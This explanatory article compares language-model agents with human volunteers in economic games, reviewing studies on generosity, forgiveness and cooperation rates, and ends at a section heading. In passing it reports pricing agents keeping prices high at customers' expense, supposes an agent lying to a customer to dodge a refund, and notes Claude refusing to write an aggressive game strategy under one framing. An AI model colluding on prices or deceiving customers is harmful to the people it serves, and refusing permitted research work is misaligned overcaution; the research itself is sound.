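# Settings where language model agents act less cooperatively than humans

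## What does it mean for an AI agent to be less cooperative than a person?

A language model agent is a language model that chooses actions over several steps, either for itself in a game or on behalf of a user or firm. Since about 2022, economists and computer scientists have tested language models in games that experimental economists designed for human volunteers, such as dividing a sum of money with a stranger or deciding whether to help a partner at some cost to oneself. In the simplest of these games, the models have usually acted more generously than the volunteers.

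Brookins and DeBacker (2024), in *Playing games with GPT*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player can gain at the other's expense. The model cooperated about 65% of the time, against 37% for people in laboratory experiments. (The replication files that Brookins and DeBacker posted date the runs to June 2023, so the model is several generations old.)

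Newer models show the same tendency in the dictator game, where one player receives some money and decides alone how much to give an anonymous second player. People give about 28–30% on average. Petr Parshakov's group at the Perm campus of HSE University in Russia tested ten American, Chinese and Russian models, which gave 41–68% more than people did, according to the news site Rambler. If that comparison uses the 28–30% average, the models gave away roughly 40–50% of the money. In a second version, the dictator could also take money from the other player. The models did so 29% less often than people, and took less when they did. GPT-4-mini and Qwen were the most generous, while Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and LLaMA came closest to human behaviour. Parshakov argues that models have no preferences or motives of their own, and he prefers to speak of altruistic-looking behaviour in an experimental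 task. The same caution applies to behaviour that looks selfish.

Language model agents tend to be generous, but there are exceptions. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues found that GPT-4 keeps defecting after its partner defects once. In other experiments, agents that set prices for competing sellers have kept them high. Whether either result shows that an agent is less cooperative than a person depends on what cooperation means and on which people, if any, the experimenters measured.

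### The prisoner's dilemma

Cooperation is an action that costs the actor something, or forgoes a gain, and benefits the other players in the interaction. Defection is the choice that pays the player more at the other players' expense. In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose between the two at the same moment, and a standard version pays them these points:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
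| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 point by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore scores more by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This makes mutual defection the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Yet both players do worse than if they had both cooperated, earning 1 point each instead of 3.

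If both players know when a repeated game ends, the reasoning that leads them to defect in a single round still applies, even though a player who defects in one round might expect retaliation in the next. In a ten-round game, both defect in round ten because there is no later round in which to retaliate. Both can foresee this in round nine, so they know that nothing they do then will affect round ten, and they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning carries back to round one (economists call this backward induction), and the players finish with 10 points each instead of the 30 each they would have earned by cooperating throughout.

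The argument holds only if each player cares only about their own points and is confident that the other player will follow the same chain of reasoning. If A thinks B may well cooperate until near the end, even a selfish A does better by cooperating for a while. Human volunteers cooperate at rates well above zero in games of fixed length, so a player who defects throughout a ten-round game matches the theory but is less cooperative than a typical person.

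Language models can also cooperate in such games for reasons that have little to do with kindness. Guo (2023), in *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, had copies of GPT-4 play each other for five rounds, with payoffs of $300, $200, $100 and $0. The prompt told each copy to pretend to be a human with certain traits, including either "fairness concern" or "selfishness", and Guo ran 100 games for each pairing. Cooperation stayed high only when both copies had the fairness instruction. Guo then used GPT-4 to classify the reasons that players wrote before each choice. Players gave building a reputation as a reason for almost all of the cooperative choices in the first four rounds, and altruism for fewer than 20%. Some of the cooperation, especially in the last round, came from a mistake. Players wrote as though defecting might provoke the partner to defect in that same round, which is impossible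 when both choose at once. A more capable model that stopped making this mistake would score as less cooperative, even if it gave the same weight to the other player.

The calculation changes when the players don't know which round will be the last. Suppose that after every round there is a probability *p* of another, so there is no known final round from which to reason backwards. Suppose also that B cooperates until A defects once, and then defects for good. If A always cooperates, A can expect 3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² and so on, which sums to 3/(1 − *p*). If A defects now, A gets 5 at once and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). With these payoffs and this partner, an entirely selfish player does at least as well by cooperating whenever *p* is 1/2 or more.

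A more forgiving partner can sustain cooperation only if the game is expected to last longer. Under tit for tat, B cooperates first and then copies whatever A did in the previous round. A can exploit this by alternating between defecting and cooperating, which earns 5, then 0, then 5 again. Steady cooperation does at least as well only if *p* is at least 2/3. Harsh punishment therefore makes some strategic sense, even though it can end a partnership over one mistake.

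When players don't know which round will be the last, always defecting is still an equilibrium, however likely another round is, because neither player gains by being the only one to cooperate. But the unknown end also adds cooperative equilibria. A model's defection is therefore much harder to justify in theory in an open-ended game than in a single round, and it matters a good deal whether the experimenters told the model how many rounds to expect.

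### Who benefits from cooperation

The payoff table lists payoffs only for the two players. That is harmless in a laboratory, where the experimenter supplies the money, but in a market the players' gains come from someone the table leaves out.

Two sellers of the same product can each keep their price high, which is cooperation, or undercut the other, which is defection. Both do well if both keep prices high. If only one undercuts, it takes the other's customers, and if both do, both lose profit. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and sellers who keep prices high are cooperating by the definition above, but their customers pay more as a result. Conduct is prosocial when it benefits others in general, including people outside the interaction, so here the prosocial choice is to defect by cutting the price.

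Pricing agents that keep prices high are poor evidence that language models cooperate too little. If anything, the agents cooperate too well with each other, at customers' expense. The experiments still matter for anyone worried about uncooperative AI, because the underlying worry is about harm to other people, including customers.

The reverse problem arises when an agent is generous with someone else's money. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested a range of models in this game. Some came close to the theoretical benchmark of offering very little, some made offers similar to people's, and some gave away more than half. Offering more than half looks admirable when the model plays for itself, but if it were bargaining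 for a principal (the person or firm for whom an agent acts), the principal would pay for that generosity. A model that bargains hard serves its principal better, though it treats the other side worse.

Refusals are also hard to classify. People often refuse offers below roughly 30% of the sum, which costs them money and costs the proposer more. On the strict definition this is uncooperative, since nobody in the interaction gains from it. But the prospect of refusal also makes greedy offers risky. Several studies find that models refuse fewer unfair offers than people do, and it isn't obvious that a population of such responders would end up with fairer splits.

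### Four yardsticks

Showing that a model is "less cooperative than humans" requires data on both, but many studies collect data only from the model. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) tabulates fifteen studies of language models in strategic games and lists the source of each study's human baseline, the measured behaviour of people in the same or a similar situation. Nine of the table's entries rely on earlier published experiments, and two have no human data, although Teo introduces all fifteen as direct comparisons with human subjects. The count is rough because Teo worked alone and largely from abstracts, but it gives a fair idea of how rarely researchers recruit people to take the same test as the model.

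The best way to test whether an AI agent is less cooperative than a person is to compare it with people under the same protocol. If researchers give both the same instructions, payoffs, number of rounds and kind of partner, any difference in cooperation is hard to blame on the set-up. The comparison is still imperfect, because volunteers usually play for real money, whereas a model's points are worth nothing. A hundred runs of one model also sample a single system, so their spread can differ from that of a hundred volunteers with different temperaments, even when the averages match.

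To test whether a model cooperates less than a person would in its place, researchers need a control group of people playing people. Akata and colleagues had models play against people as well as against each other. Games between a model and a person show how the model treats the person and how the person responds, but they don't show whether another person in the model's place would have cooperated more.

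**Published laboratory data.** Taking the human figure from earlier work costs little, and the sample can be very large. The University of Michigan's *ChatGPT acts more altruistically, cooperatively than humans* (2024) describes a comparison with the choices of 108,000 people. But human generosity varies a lot between experiments. The ten-model study from Perm puts average human giving in the dictator game at 28–30%. A separate paper on gender differences, *Гендерные различия в игре диктатора* (Parshakov, Paklina and colleagues, 2026), adapted a 1998 experiment by Eckel and Grossman in which men gave $0.82 out of $10 and women $1.60. Five models gave an average of 3.57 when prompted with male profiles and 4.18 with female ones. That made them between two and a half and four and a half times as generous as the 1998 volunteers, but at most one and a half times as generous as the 28–30% average.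 A model that gave 20% would be more generous than the 1998 volunteers but less generous than the 28–30% average.

The model's results are no more stable than the human ones. Guo also ran the ultimatum game and compared the results with a review of 37 papers in which human proposers offered 40% on average. GPT-4 offered about 40% when instructed to be fair and about 30% when instructed to be selfish, so whether it was less generous than people depended on one phrase in the prompt. Training data may also skew the comparison, because it includes the classic games and their textbook solutions, while most human volunteers first encounter the games in the laboratory.

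Nash equilibrium is a theoretical benchmark that is exact and requires no volunteers, so it is attractive where recruiting people would be expensive. It can show how far a model departs from self-interested play, but not how the model compares with people, because people depart from it too. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the equilibrium rate of cooperation is zero, while the human rate in Brookins and DeBacker's comparison was 37%. A model that cooperated 20% of the time would cooperate more than the equilibrium predicts but less than the volunteers did. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (2025) includes both human data and Nash predictions, and the Qwen model's behavior there is close to the Nash predictions.

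Teo groups cooperation with convergence on the Nash equilibrium, describing models as consistently "more fair, cooperative, or Nash-converging than humans". In the prisoner's dilemma these are opposite results, because moving towards the Nash equilibrium means cooperating less. Teo also proposes that a model reproduces the textbook solution of any well-known game, while people deviate from it. That would fit the studies in which stronger reasoning brings a model's bargaining closer to theory, but it fits GPT-3.5's 65% cooperation badly, since the prisoner's dilemma is one of the best-known games.

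In pricing, the usual benchmark is the one-round Nash equilibrium, the price competing sellers would charge if they set prices only once. Economists call any higher price supracompetitive. Human managers in the same market might also have charged a supracompetitive price, but the pricing study in Teo's table had no human participants, so it can't show whether they would have.

The last basis for comparison is **a legal or ethical norm**, a rule about what an agent ought to do. An agent that lies to a customer to avoid paying a refund has done something wrong however often people tell the same lie, and that may be all a firm needs to know to decide whether to deploy it. Researchers can also measure social norms directly. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) does this for the dictator and ultimatum games with the Krupka-Weber method, in which participants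 rate how socially appropriate each possible action is and earn a reward for matching other participants' ratings. It tests whether people hold a model that divides money on their behalf to a different standard from the one they apply to themselves. If they do, behaving as a person would may not be good enough.

An agent's breaking a norm is little evidence that a person would have kept it. People also lie to customers, particularly when they have a sales target to meet. To show that the agent is worse than a human employee, researchers would have to give employees the same target and the same opportunity to lie.

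## Do language models forgive a partner who defects once?

The claim that language models are unforgiving comes mainly from one experiment with GPT-4 by Akata and colleagues. The first version of their paper, posted in May 2023, covered OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The version they published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 added Anthropic's Claude 2, Meta's Llama 2 and an experiment with human participants.

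In the main test, a model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the number of rounds stated in the prompt. Mutual cooperation paid each player 8 points and mutual defection paid each 5. If only one player defected, that player got 10 and the other got 0. Akata and colleagues labelled the two options J and F to avoid steering the model with loaded words. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0, so that each model gave its most probable answer. They also limited each answer to a single token (a word or part of a word), so the model could not reason in writing before choosing.

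One of the partners was a script that defected in round 1 and cooperated in the other nine rounds, whatever the model did. GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and then defected in all nine remaining rounds, scoring 90 points to the script's 10. It did not forgive the single defection, even though its partner had gone back to cooperating.

The other four models did not do this. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which each model defected against three scripted partners.

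| Model | Partner always cooperates | Partner defects once | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 90 | 10 | 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

GPT-3 and Llama 2 cooperated in every round, even with a partner that never did. Claude 2 defected most of the time against every partner. GPT-3.5 forgave the one-time defector, yet it defected in nine rounds out of ten against the partner that always cooperated. Only GPT-4 both cooperated fully with a cooperative partner and stopped cooperating for good after one defection. So even in 2023, this pattern was specific to GPT-4.

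At temperature 0 a model gives nearly the same answers whenever it sees the same prompt, so varying the prompt is more informative than repeating the game. Akata and colleagues changed the order and the letters of the options, turned the points into dollars or coins, added cover stories, stated an explicit goal, lengthened the game and described the payoffs in words instead of numbers. Across the combinations of letters and currencies, GPT-4 and the script cooperated together in at most one round in ten, except in two combinations that used coins. Akata and colleagues conclude that the refusal to forgive didn't depend on the prompt. That seems mostly right, although it's odd that coins should make any difference.

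Two further runs changed the information GPT-4 had about its partner. In one, the prompt said that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds, earning 95 points instead of 90. It's therefore unlikely that GPT-4 had kept defecting only because it failed to recognize that the partner was cooperating again.

In one run, a prompt saying that players sometimes make mistakes was enough to make GPT-4 cooperate again after its partner defected.

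### What refusing to forgive costs

Whether permanent defection raises the model's score depends on the partner. Under the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the previous section, a model that cooperates in round 1 while its partner defects starts with 0 points and the partner with 5. The table shows the scores after ten rounds against two such partners. One is the script that defects once. The other defects in round 1 by accident and then plays tit for tat, copying the model's previous move.

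| Partner | Model's choice from round 2 on | Model's score | Partner's score | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Always defect | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Script | Always cooperate | 27 | 32 | 59 |
| Tit for tat after a slip | Always defect | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| Tit for tat after a slip | Always cooperate | 27 | 32 | 59 |

Against the scripted partner, the model earns 5 points in each of the nine remaining rounds if it defects and 3 if it cooperates. Defecting leaves the partner much worse off and lowers the joint total from 6 points a round to 5. The gap was wider in the actual experiment, where mutual cooperation produced 16 points a round and a lone defection only 10. GPT-4's defections reduced the joint total from 154 to 100.

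The tit-for-tat partner cooperates in round 2 because the model cooperated in round 1. If the model defects in round 2 and keeps defecting, it gets 5 points in that round but only 1 point in each of the last eight, because the partner copies its defections. It finishes with 13 points, less than half of what it would earn by forgiving. An entirely selfish player who knew the partner was playing tit-for-tat would also forgive, and would defect only in round 10, finishing with 29 points.

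After round 1 the two partners look the same. If *q* is the probability that the partner is the script, which puts up with defection, then permanent defection earns 45*q* + 13(1 − *q*) on average. This exceeds 27 only when *q* is above about 44%. With the payoffs that GPT-4 actually faced, the threshold is 55%.

A selfish player doesn't have to commit to a strategy in round 2, though. It can defect in rounds 2 and 3 and see whether the partner retaliates in round 3. If the partner keeps cooperating, the player can keep defecting and collect the full 45 points. If the partner is playing tit for tat, the player can cooperate from round 4 and finish with 24 points, only 3 fewer than if it had forgiven at once. GPT-4 made exactly these moves against the scripted partner, so we can't tell from this one game whether it was holding a grudge or calculating its best score.

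### Was GPT-4 just playing the equilibrium?

Akata and colleagues note that constant defection is the equilibrium when both players know which round is the last. On this view, GPT-4 did nothing wrong and was better at the game than people are. Their scoring method favors this view because it divides a model's own points by the most it could have earned and ignores what happens to the partner. GPT-4 scored 0.871 across the prisoner's dilemma family of games, the highest of the five models.

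GPT-4's play against other partners doesn't fit this defence. An equilibrium player would defect in round 1 against any partner, but GPT-4 opened with cooperation. It then cooperated in all ten rounds with both the script that always cooperated and a copy of itself, including the last round, when the partner had no chance to retaliate. Defecting throughout against the cooperative script would have earned it 100 points instead of 80.

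GPT-4's play looks much more like grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting for good. With the experiment's payoffs, two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium in an open-ended game if the probability of another round is at least 2/5. That result doesn't apply to the game GPT-4 was playing, which had a known end, and it isn't clear that GPT-4 was tracking the difference. Akata and colleagues also varied the probability of another round and found that GPT-4 didn't adjust, whereas people often cooperate more when they expect to meet again.

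GPT-4's play fits self-interest better in the run where it knew the partner's plan, since it then took every available point. But a consistently self-interested player would have exploited the partner that always cooperated without being told its plan. The equilibrium objection shows that GPT-4's defection against the script was profitable, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4 defected there and never where the partner had behaved well.

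Self-interest seems an even less convincing explanation in a second game, the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. In the version that Akata and colleagues used, each player earned 10 points for matching on their preferred option, 7 for matching on the other, and nothing for failing to match. People often settle into taking turns, so Akata and colleagues wrote a script that alternated between the two options, starting with the one that GPT-4 preferred.

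GPT-4 chose its own preferred option in every round. It matched the script half the time and scored 50 points to the script's 35. Taking turns would have earned each of them 85. GPT-4 lost many points by never switching, unlike when it defected permanently against the partner that had defected once.

GPT-4 could predict the script's alternation but didn't use the prediction when choosing its own moves. It predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 when Akata and colleagues asked for the partner's next move during the game, and from round 3 when they showed it the same game as one between two other players. They then made GPT-4 write down a prediction before each choice, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting, and it began to alternate from round 5.

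Akata and colleagues describe GPT-4 as "unforgiving and selfish" in the prisoner's dilemma. Its play in the Battle of the Sexes suggests that "rigid" is more accurate than "selfish", since a selfish player who could predict its partner's alternation would have gone along with it. The single-token answers may have contributed, because GPT-4 had no room to reason from a prediction to a choice unless the prompt provided it. Models that reason at length before answering don't have this limitation.

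### How forgiving are people?

The human study closest to this question is *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012). People played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the game sometimes switched a player's intended move to the opposite one, so a player who saw a defection couldn't be sure the partner had meant it.

People cooperated substantially more when the payoffs made cooperation an equilibrium, and in those conditions cooperative strategies also earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were lenient, meaning they didn't retaliate for a first defection. Many were also forgiving, meaning they tried to return to cooperation after punishing the partner. GPT-4 was neither lenient nor forgiving in its main run, but it did return to cooperation when the prompt mentioned mistakes.

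The title of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* describes the strategies that did well, and the average volunteer may have been less patient. Players used a wide range of strategies, which Fudenberg and colleagues take as a sign that the players hadn't fully learned how others were playing. The result looks fairly solid, since FORRT's atlas of replication attempts lists one replication of the paper, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and counts it as successful.

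Forgiveness made more sense for these people than for GPT-4, because their partners' defections could be accidents and their games had no fixed last round. The fairest comparison is with the run in which the prompt told GPT-4 that players make mistakes, and GPT-4 forgave in that run too. Without such a hint, it did not forgive even a single defection.

Akata and colleagues recruited 195 people for a different purpose. Each played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and ten of the Battle of the Sexes for a small bonus. Participants knew that their partner might be a person or a machine, but all of them played GPT-4. Some played the ordinary version, and others played the version that predicted their move before choosing its own. The predicting version produced slightly more mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, though people's scores hardly changed. In the Battle of the Sexes, it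 raised both coordination and scores. Participants were also more likely to take it for a human.

This shows that people can get on better with GPT-4 when its prompt is changed. It doesn't show how people would act in the situation where GPT-4 defected nine times in a row, because no participant played against another person or the script that defects once.

### Do newer models hold grudges?

Later research gives little reason to think that GPT-4's behaviour carried over to its successors, although most of it tests forgiveness less directly.

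The best evidence comes from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), in which Willis, Du and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in plain language. They asked for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, and each model wrote 25 of each kind for every style of prompt. GPT-4o then turned each strategy into computer code, and the programs played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

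The neutral strategies are the most relevant because nobody told the model to cooperate. Like the cooperative strategies, they tended to cooperate in round 1 and then play roughly tit for tat. A tit-for-tat player facing a partner scripted to defect once retaliates in round 2 and cooperates from round 3, whereas GPT-4 went back to cooperating only after a hint about mistakes.

Willis and colleagues also ran matches in which every move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite. These matches test forgiveness well because accidental defections keep happening. For comparison, two players who always try to cooperate would average 2.89 points a round. Two tit-for-tat players would average 2.25 in a long match, because each slip sets off a string of retaliations that only another slip can end. Two grim-trigger players would soon be defecting for good and average about 1.29. Under the basic prompt,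 GPT-4o's neutral strategies averaged 2.55 against each other and Claude's averaged 2.31. Both models therefore wrote strategies that recovered from accidents far better than grim trigger, and GPT-4o's did noticeably better than tit for tat.

The aggressive strategies, by contrast, usually opened with defection, and GPT-4o's cooperated in fewer than a third of rounds. Some of Claude's aggressive strategies still tried cooperating after several rounds of mutual defection. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy when the game was presented as a story about academics deciding whether to share their findings, so Willis and colleagues changed the story to one about commercial engineering.

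These results don't quite contradict Akata and colleagues. Writing a strategy in advance is a different task from choosing one move at a time, so a model might recommend tit for tat, the most famous strategy for this game, and still not play it. Willis and colleagues noticed that both models fell back on game theory even when the prompt disguised the game as, for instance, a negotiation over trade protocols. Their study had no human players. The human comparison was a tournament against 11 standard algorithms written by people, in which the neutral and cooperative strategies did well and the aggressive ones did poorly.

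*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) did have models choose move by move. Four small open models took on the personas of 20 invented people and played 15 rounds against GPT-4.1 mini, chatting in Portuguese before each choice. Both sides cooperated in about 74% of rounds. Phi-4 and Ministral 3B cooperated throughout most of their games. Gemma 3 12B sometimes played grim trigger at a low temperature and moved towards tit for tat at a higher one, which is relevant to GPT-4's result because that result comes from a temperature of 0.

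However, the grim-trigger label is loose. Under Leon and colleagues' rule, a player who opens with cooperation and has defected at least once can count as grim trigger if the partner defects in the final round, because there are no later rounds to forgive in. The partner also did not follow a fixed sequence of moves, so some models may have had few defections to forgive. The study had no human players.

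*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) makes the broadest claim in the models' favour. It reports that models playing against 240 classic strategies were "nice", "provocable" and "generous", meaning that they cooperated first, retaliated when provoked and let some defections pass. The evidence is weak, because the paper doesn't name the models and its table of forgiveness scores covers only the classic strategies. It also compares the models with just ten people, and its text contradicts its figures. The paper says people cooperated more than the model after a partner changed strategy, but the figures are 62.3% for people and 66.8% for the model.

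Researchers still cite the 2023 result as though it applied to language models generally. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites it, along with two other studies from 2023 and 2024, for the claim that trust is difficult to restore after a betrayal. The paper's experiments track a model's estimate of its opponent sentence by sentence as the model reasons. The two opponents that react to the model, tit for tat and grim trigger, defect only after the model has defected, so these games can show whether a model defects first but not whether it forgives a partner who does.

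*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) has a design better suited to this question. Models play against 13 scripted strategies, including suspicious tit for tat, which defects in round 1 and then copies the model's previous move, just like the partner in the arithmetic above whose first defection was a slip. Against that strategy, a model that cooperated in round 1 can't profit by defecting for the rest of the game, so doing so would be hard to defend as good play. The paper mainly finds that cooperation differs between providers and between generations of models, which is another reason not to treat GPT-4 as representative.

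## Do models cooperate less than people when both play the same game?

Most models cooperate more than people do in the prisoner's dilemma, but a few cooperate much less. In a May 2026 review of fifteen studies, Teo reported that language models cooperate more than humans overall, but could verify only one pair of human and model rates, from Brookins and DeBacker's one-round game.

The review is unreliable on the exceptions. It leaves out a 2025 comparison in which two models cooperated far less than people. It also lists Llama 3 as less cooperative than people, but according to the summary of the paper it cites, all the models in that paper were at least as cooperative as the typical human player.

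*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 in 100-round games against a partner that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, repeating each game 100 times. Llama 3 cooperated in almost every round with a partner that always cooperated, but in fewer than 30% of rounds with any other partner. This looks like grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the partner first defects and then always defecting. A partner that cooperates 90% of the time first defects in round 10 on average, so a grim-trigger player would cooperate with it in only about 10 rounds out of 100. Llama 2 hardly cooperated with partners that cooperated up to 40% of the time, but it became much more cooperative once the partner's rate passed 60–70%. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20–40% of rounds even with partners that mostly defected.

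No person played against these random partners. Fontana and colleagues instead compared the models with strategies that earlier researchers had inferred from games between people, and concluded that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people, while Llama 3 was closer to them. Llama 3's low cooperation rate is also hard to interpret because the random partner's next move didn't depend on what the model had just done. Cooperating could not make the partner more likely to cooperate later, and a person who realized this might have defected just as often.

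### Games with a known or unknown end

The clearest evidence that some models cooperate less than people comes from *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025), which adapted a 2005 experiment by the economist Pedro Dal Bó and compared six models with the human cooperation rates he had published. If both players cooperated, each got 65 points, and if both defected, each got 35. If only one defected, that player got 100 and the other got 10.

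Some games lasted one, two or four rounds, and the players knew which. In the others, the chance of another round after each one was 0, 1/2 or 3/4, so the average lengths were the same. The prompt told each model that it was a UCLA undergraduate taking part in a research project. Four copies of each model played in every session, and the partners rotated so that no pair met twice. The table gives the percentage of choices that were cooperative.

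| Game | People | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 10.3 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 21.9 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 rounds | 10.1 | 25.0 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| 4 rounds | 21.4 | 30.5 | 40.6 | 46.9 | 21.1 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Continues with probability 0 | 9.2 | 100.0 | 62.5 | 31.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Continues with probability 1/2 | 27.4 | 100.0 | 65.2 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 9.0 | 1.6 |
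| Continues with probability 3/4 | 37.6 | 98.7 | 65.9 | 36.6 | 13.5 | 4.3 | 0.8 |

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost never cooperated, and they cooperated less than people in all six treatments. Both Claude models cooperated more than people in all six. GPT-4o cooperated more than people in five treatments and was one point below them in the sixth. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated more than people in the one-round and two-round games, equally often in the four-round game, and less in all three games with a continuation probability. The average across the six models was at or above the human rate in every treatment, so the average alone doesn't show how rarely o1 and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated.

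The one-round figures come from small samples. Four copies of each model played up to four matches in each of two sessions, making at most 32 decisions. DeepSeek-V3's 12.5% therefore represents at most four cooperative choices, which is weak evidence that it cooperates more than people. The low rates of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are stronger evidence because they recur in every treatment.

Both are reasoning models, trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Zheng and colleagues point out that the models' defection in the one-round game matches the Nash equilibrium. This is a weaker defence of defection when the game continues with probability 3/4, because with these payoffs two grim-trigger players can sustain cooperation if that probability is at least 35/65, or about 54%. People cooperated 37.6% of the time in that treatment, and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated 0.8% of the time.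 Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 playing each other there would have earned about 35 points each per round, compared with 65 if both had cooperated.

Still, defection earned high scores against some of the other players. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated almost regardless of what its partner did, so a model that defected against it earned close to 100 points a round and left Claude with 10. A purely selfish player would also have defected after noticing that Claude didn't retaliate.

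Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned at length before choosing, as o1 did, but it cooperated more than people in every treatment, so lengthy reasoning doesn't by itself make a model defect. The two models presumably differ because of how their developers trained them, but this experiment can't show which part of the training matters.

### Playing with the same partner or a new one

People cooperate much more when they keep the same partner. In a 2022 experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, 92 people played 100 rounds with a fixed partner and cooperated 56.1% of the time. Another 96 people changed partners from round to round and cooperated 28.5% of the time.

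Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested five small open models in a version of this experiment in October 2026. With changing partners, all five cooperated more than people did, and several exceeded 80%. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round with both fixed and changing partners. Gemma cooperated 93% of the time with a fixed partner and 88% with changing ones, and Falcon stayed above 87% in both conditions. Llama 3.1 also cooperated more than people in both, but ended the fixed-partner game close to the human rate.

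Microsoft's Phi was the only one of the five models to cooperate less than people, and only with a fixed partner, where it cooperated 28.0% of the time. It came near the human rate between rounds 10 and 20 but was far from it in the other rounds. With changing partners, Phi's rate rose to 50.0%, whereas people cooperate less when partners change. Phi's low cooperation with a fixed partner also lowered its score. It earned 177 points over the 100 rounds, compared with an average of 212 for people and 300 for Qwen.

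These results deserve less weight than those of Zheng and colleagues. Gao and Raffo seem to have run each condition only once per model. In the changing-partner condition, the human volunteers had met a series of players, but the model was only told that its opponent would change and then played an agent with no memory. The prompt also described the model as a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies, which may have discouraged calculated defection. Gao and Raffo describe Phi's rate with a fixed partner as "relatively close" to the human one, although the rates were 28.0% and 56.1%.

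### Similar totals from different behaviour

A model can cooperate as often as people and still treat its partners differently than people do. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, June 2026) tested this by rerunning a large human experiment with language models in place of the people.

Each player had a fixed position in a network and chose once per round whether to cooperate or defect with all of their neighbours. One network was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each. The other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. Two cooperators earned 7 points each. When a player defected against a cooperator, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned nothing. Two defectors also earned nothing, which makes this dilemma milder than the usual one, because a player facing a defector loses nothing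 by cooperating. In a control version of each network, the connections changed at random every round.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues first ran nine open-weight models on the lattice. The models differed widely, and Meta's Llama 4 came closest to the human data, so they used it for the rest of the study. The table compares Llama 4's average cooperation rate with that of people and gives the standard deviation across players, which shows how much individuals differed.

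| Network | People: average | Llama 4: average | People: spread | Llama 4: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Uneven network | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 points | 14.8 points |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 points | 4.7 points |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 points | 8.9 points |

Llama 4's cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as people's did. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues call the collective outcome human-like, which is a fair description of the curve. But although they had picked Llama 4 because it fitted people's behaviour, it cooperated 5 to 9 percentage points less than people in three of the four set-ups. It cooperated more than people only in the uneven network with changing neighbours.

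The models they didn't pick may have cooperated even less. Alibaba's Qwen3 cooperated the most of the nine but was the second-best match to the human data. If the ranking reflects average cooperation, the other seven must all have cooperated less than people, and by a wider margin than Llama 4, because any model between people and Qwen3 would have matched the human data better than Qwen3 did. This experiment would then be an exception to the general finding that models cooperate more than people.

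Llama 4's individual choices look less human than its averages. People's willingness to cooperate changed fairly steadily with the share of neighbours who cooperated, and how it changed depended on whether they had just cooperated or defected. Llama 4's willingness often changed more sharply. On the lattice, after an agent had defected, its response to cooperative neighbours was the opposite of the human one.

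The agents also resembled each other more than people do, which is unsurprising because they were all copies of the same model. Replacing a fifth of them with players who chose at random brought some figures closer to the human data but didn't remove the difference in how the agents responded to their neighbours. Llama 4 could therefore treat a person with cooperative neighbours quite differently than another person would, even where the overall cooperation rates are similar.

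### How far the prompt decides the result

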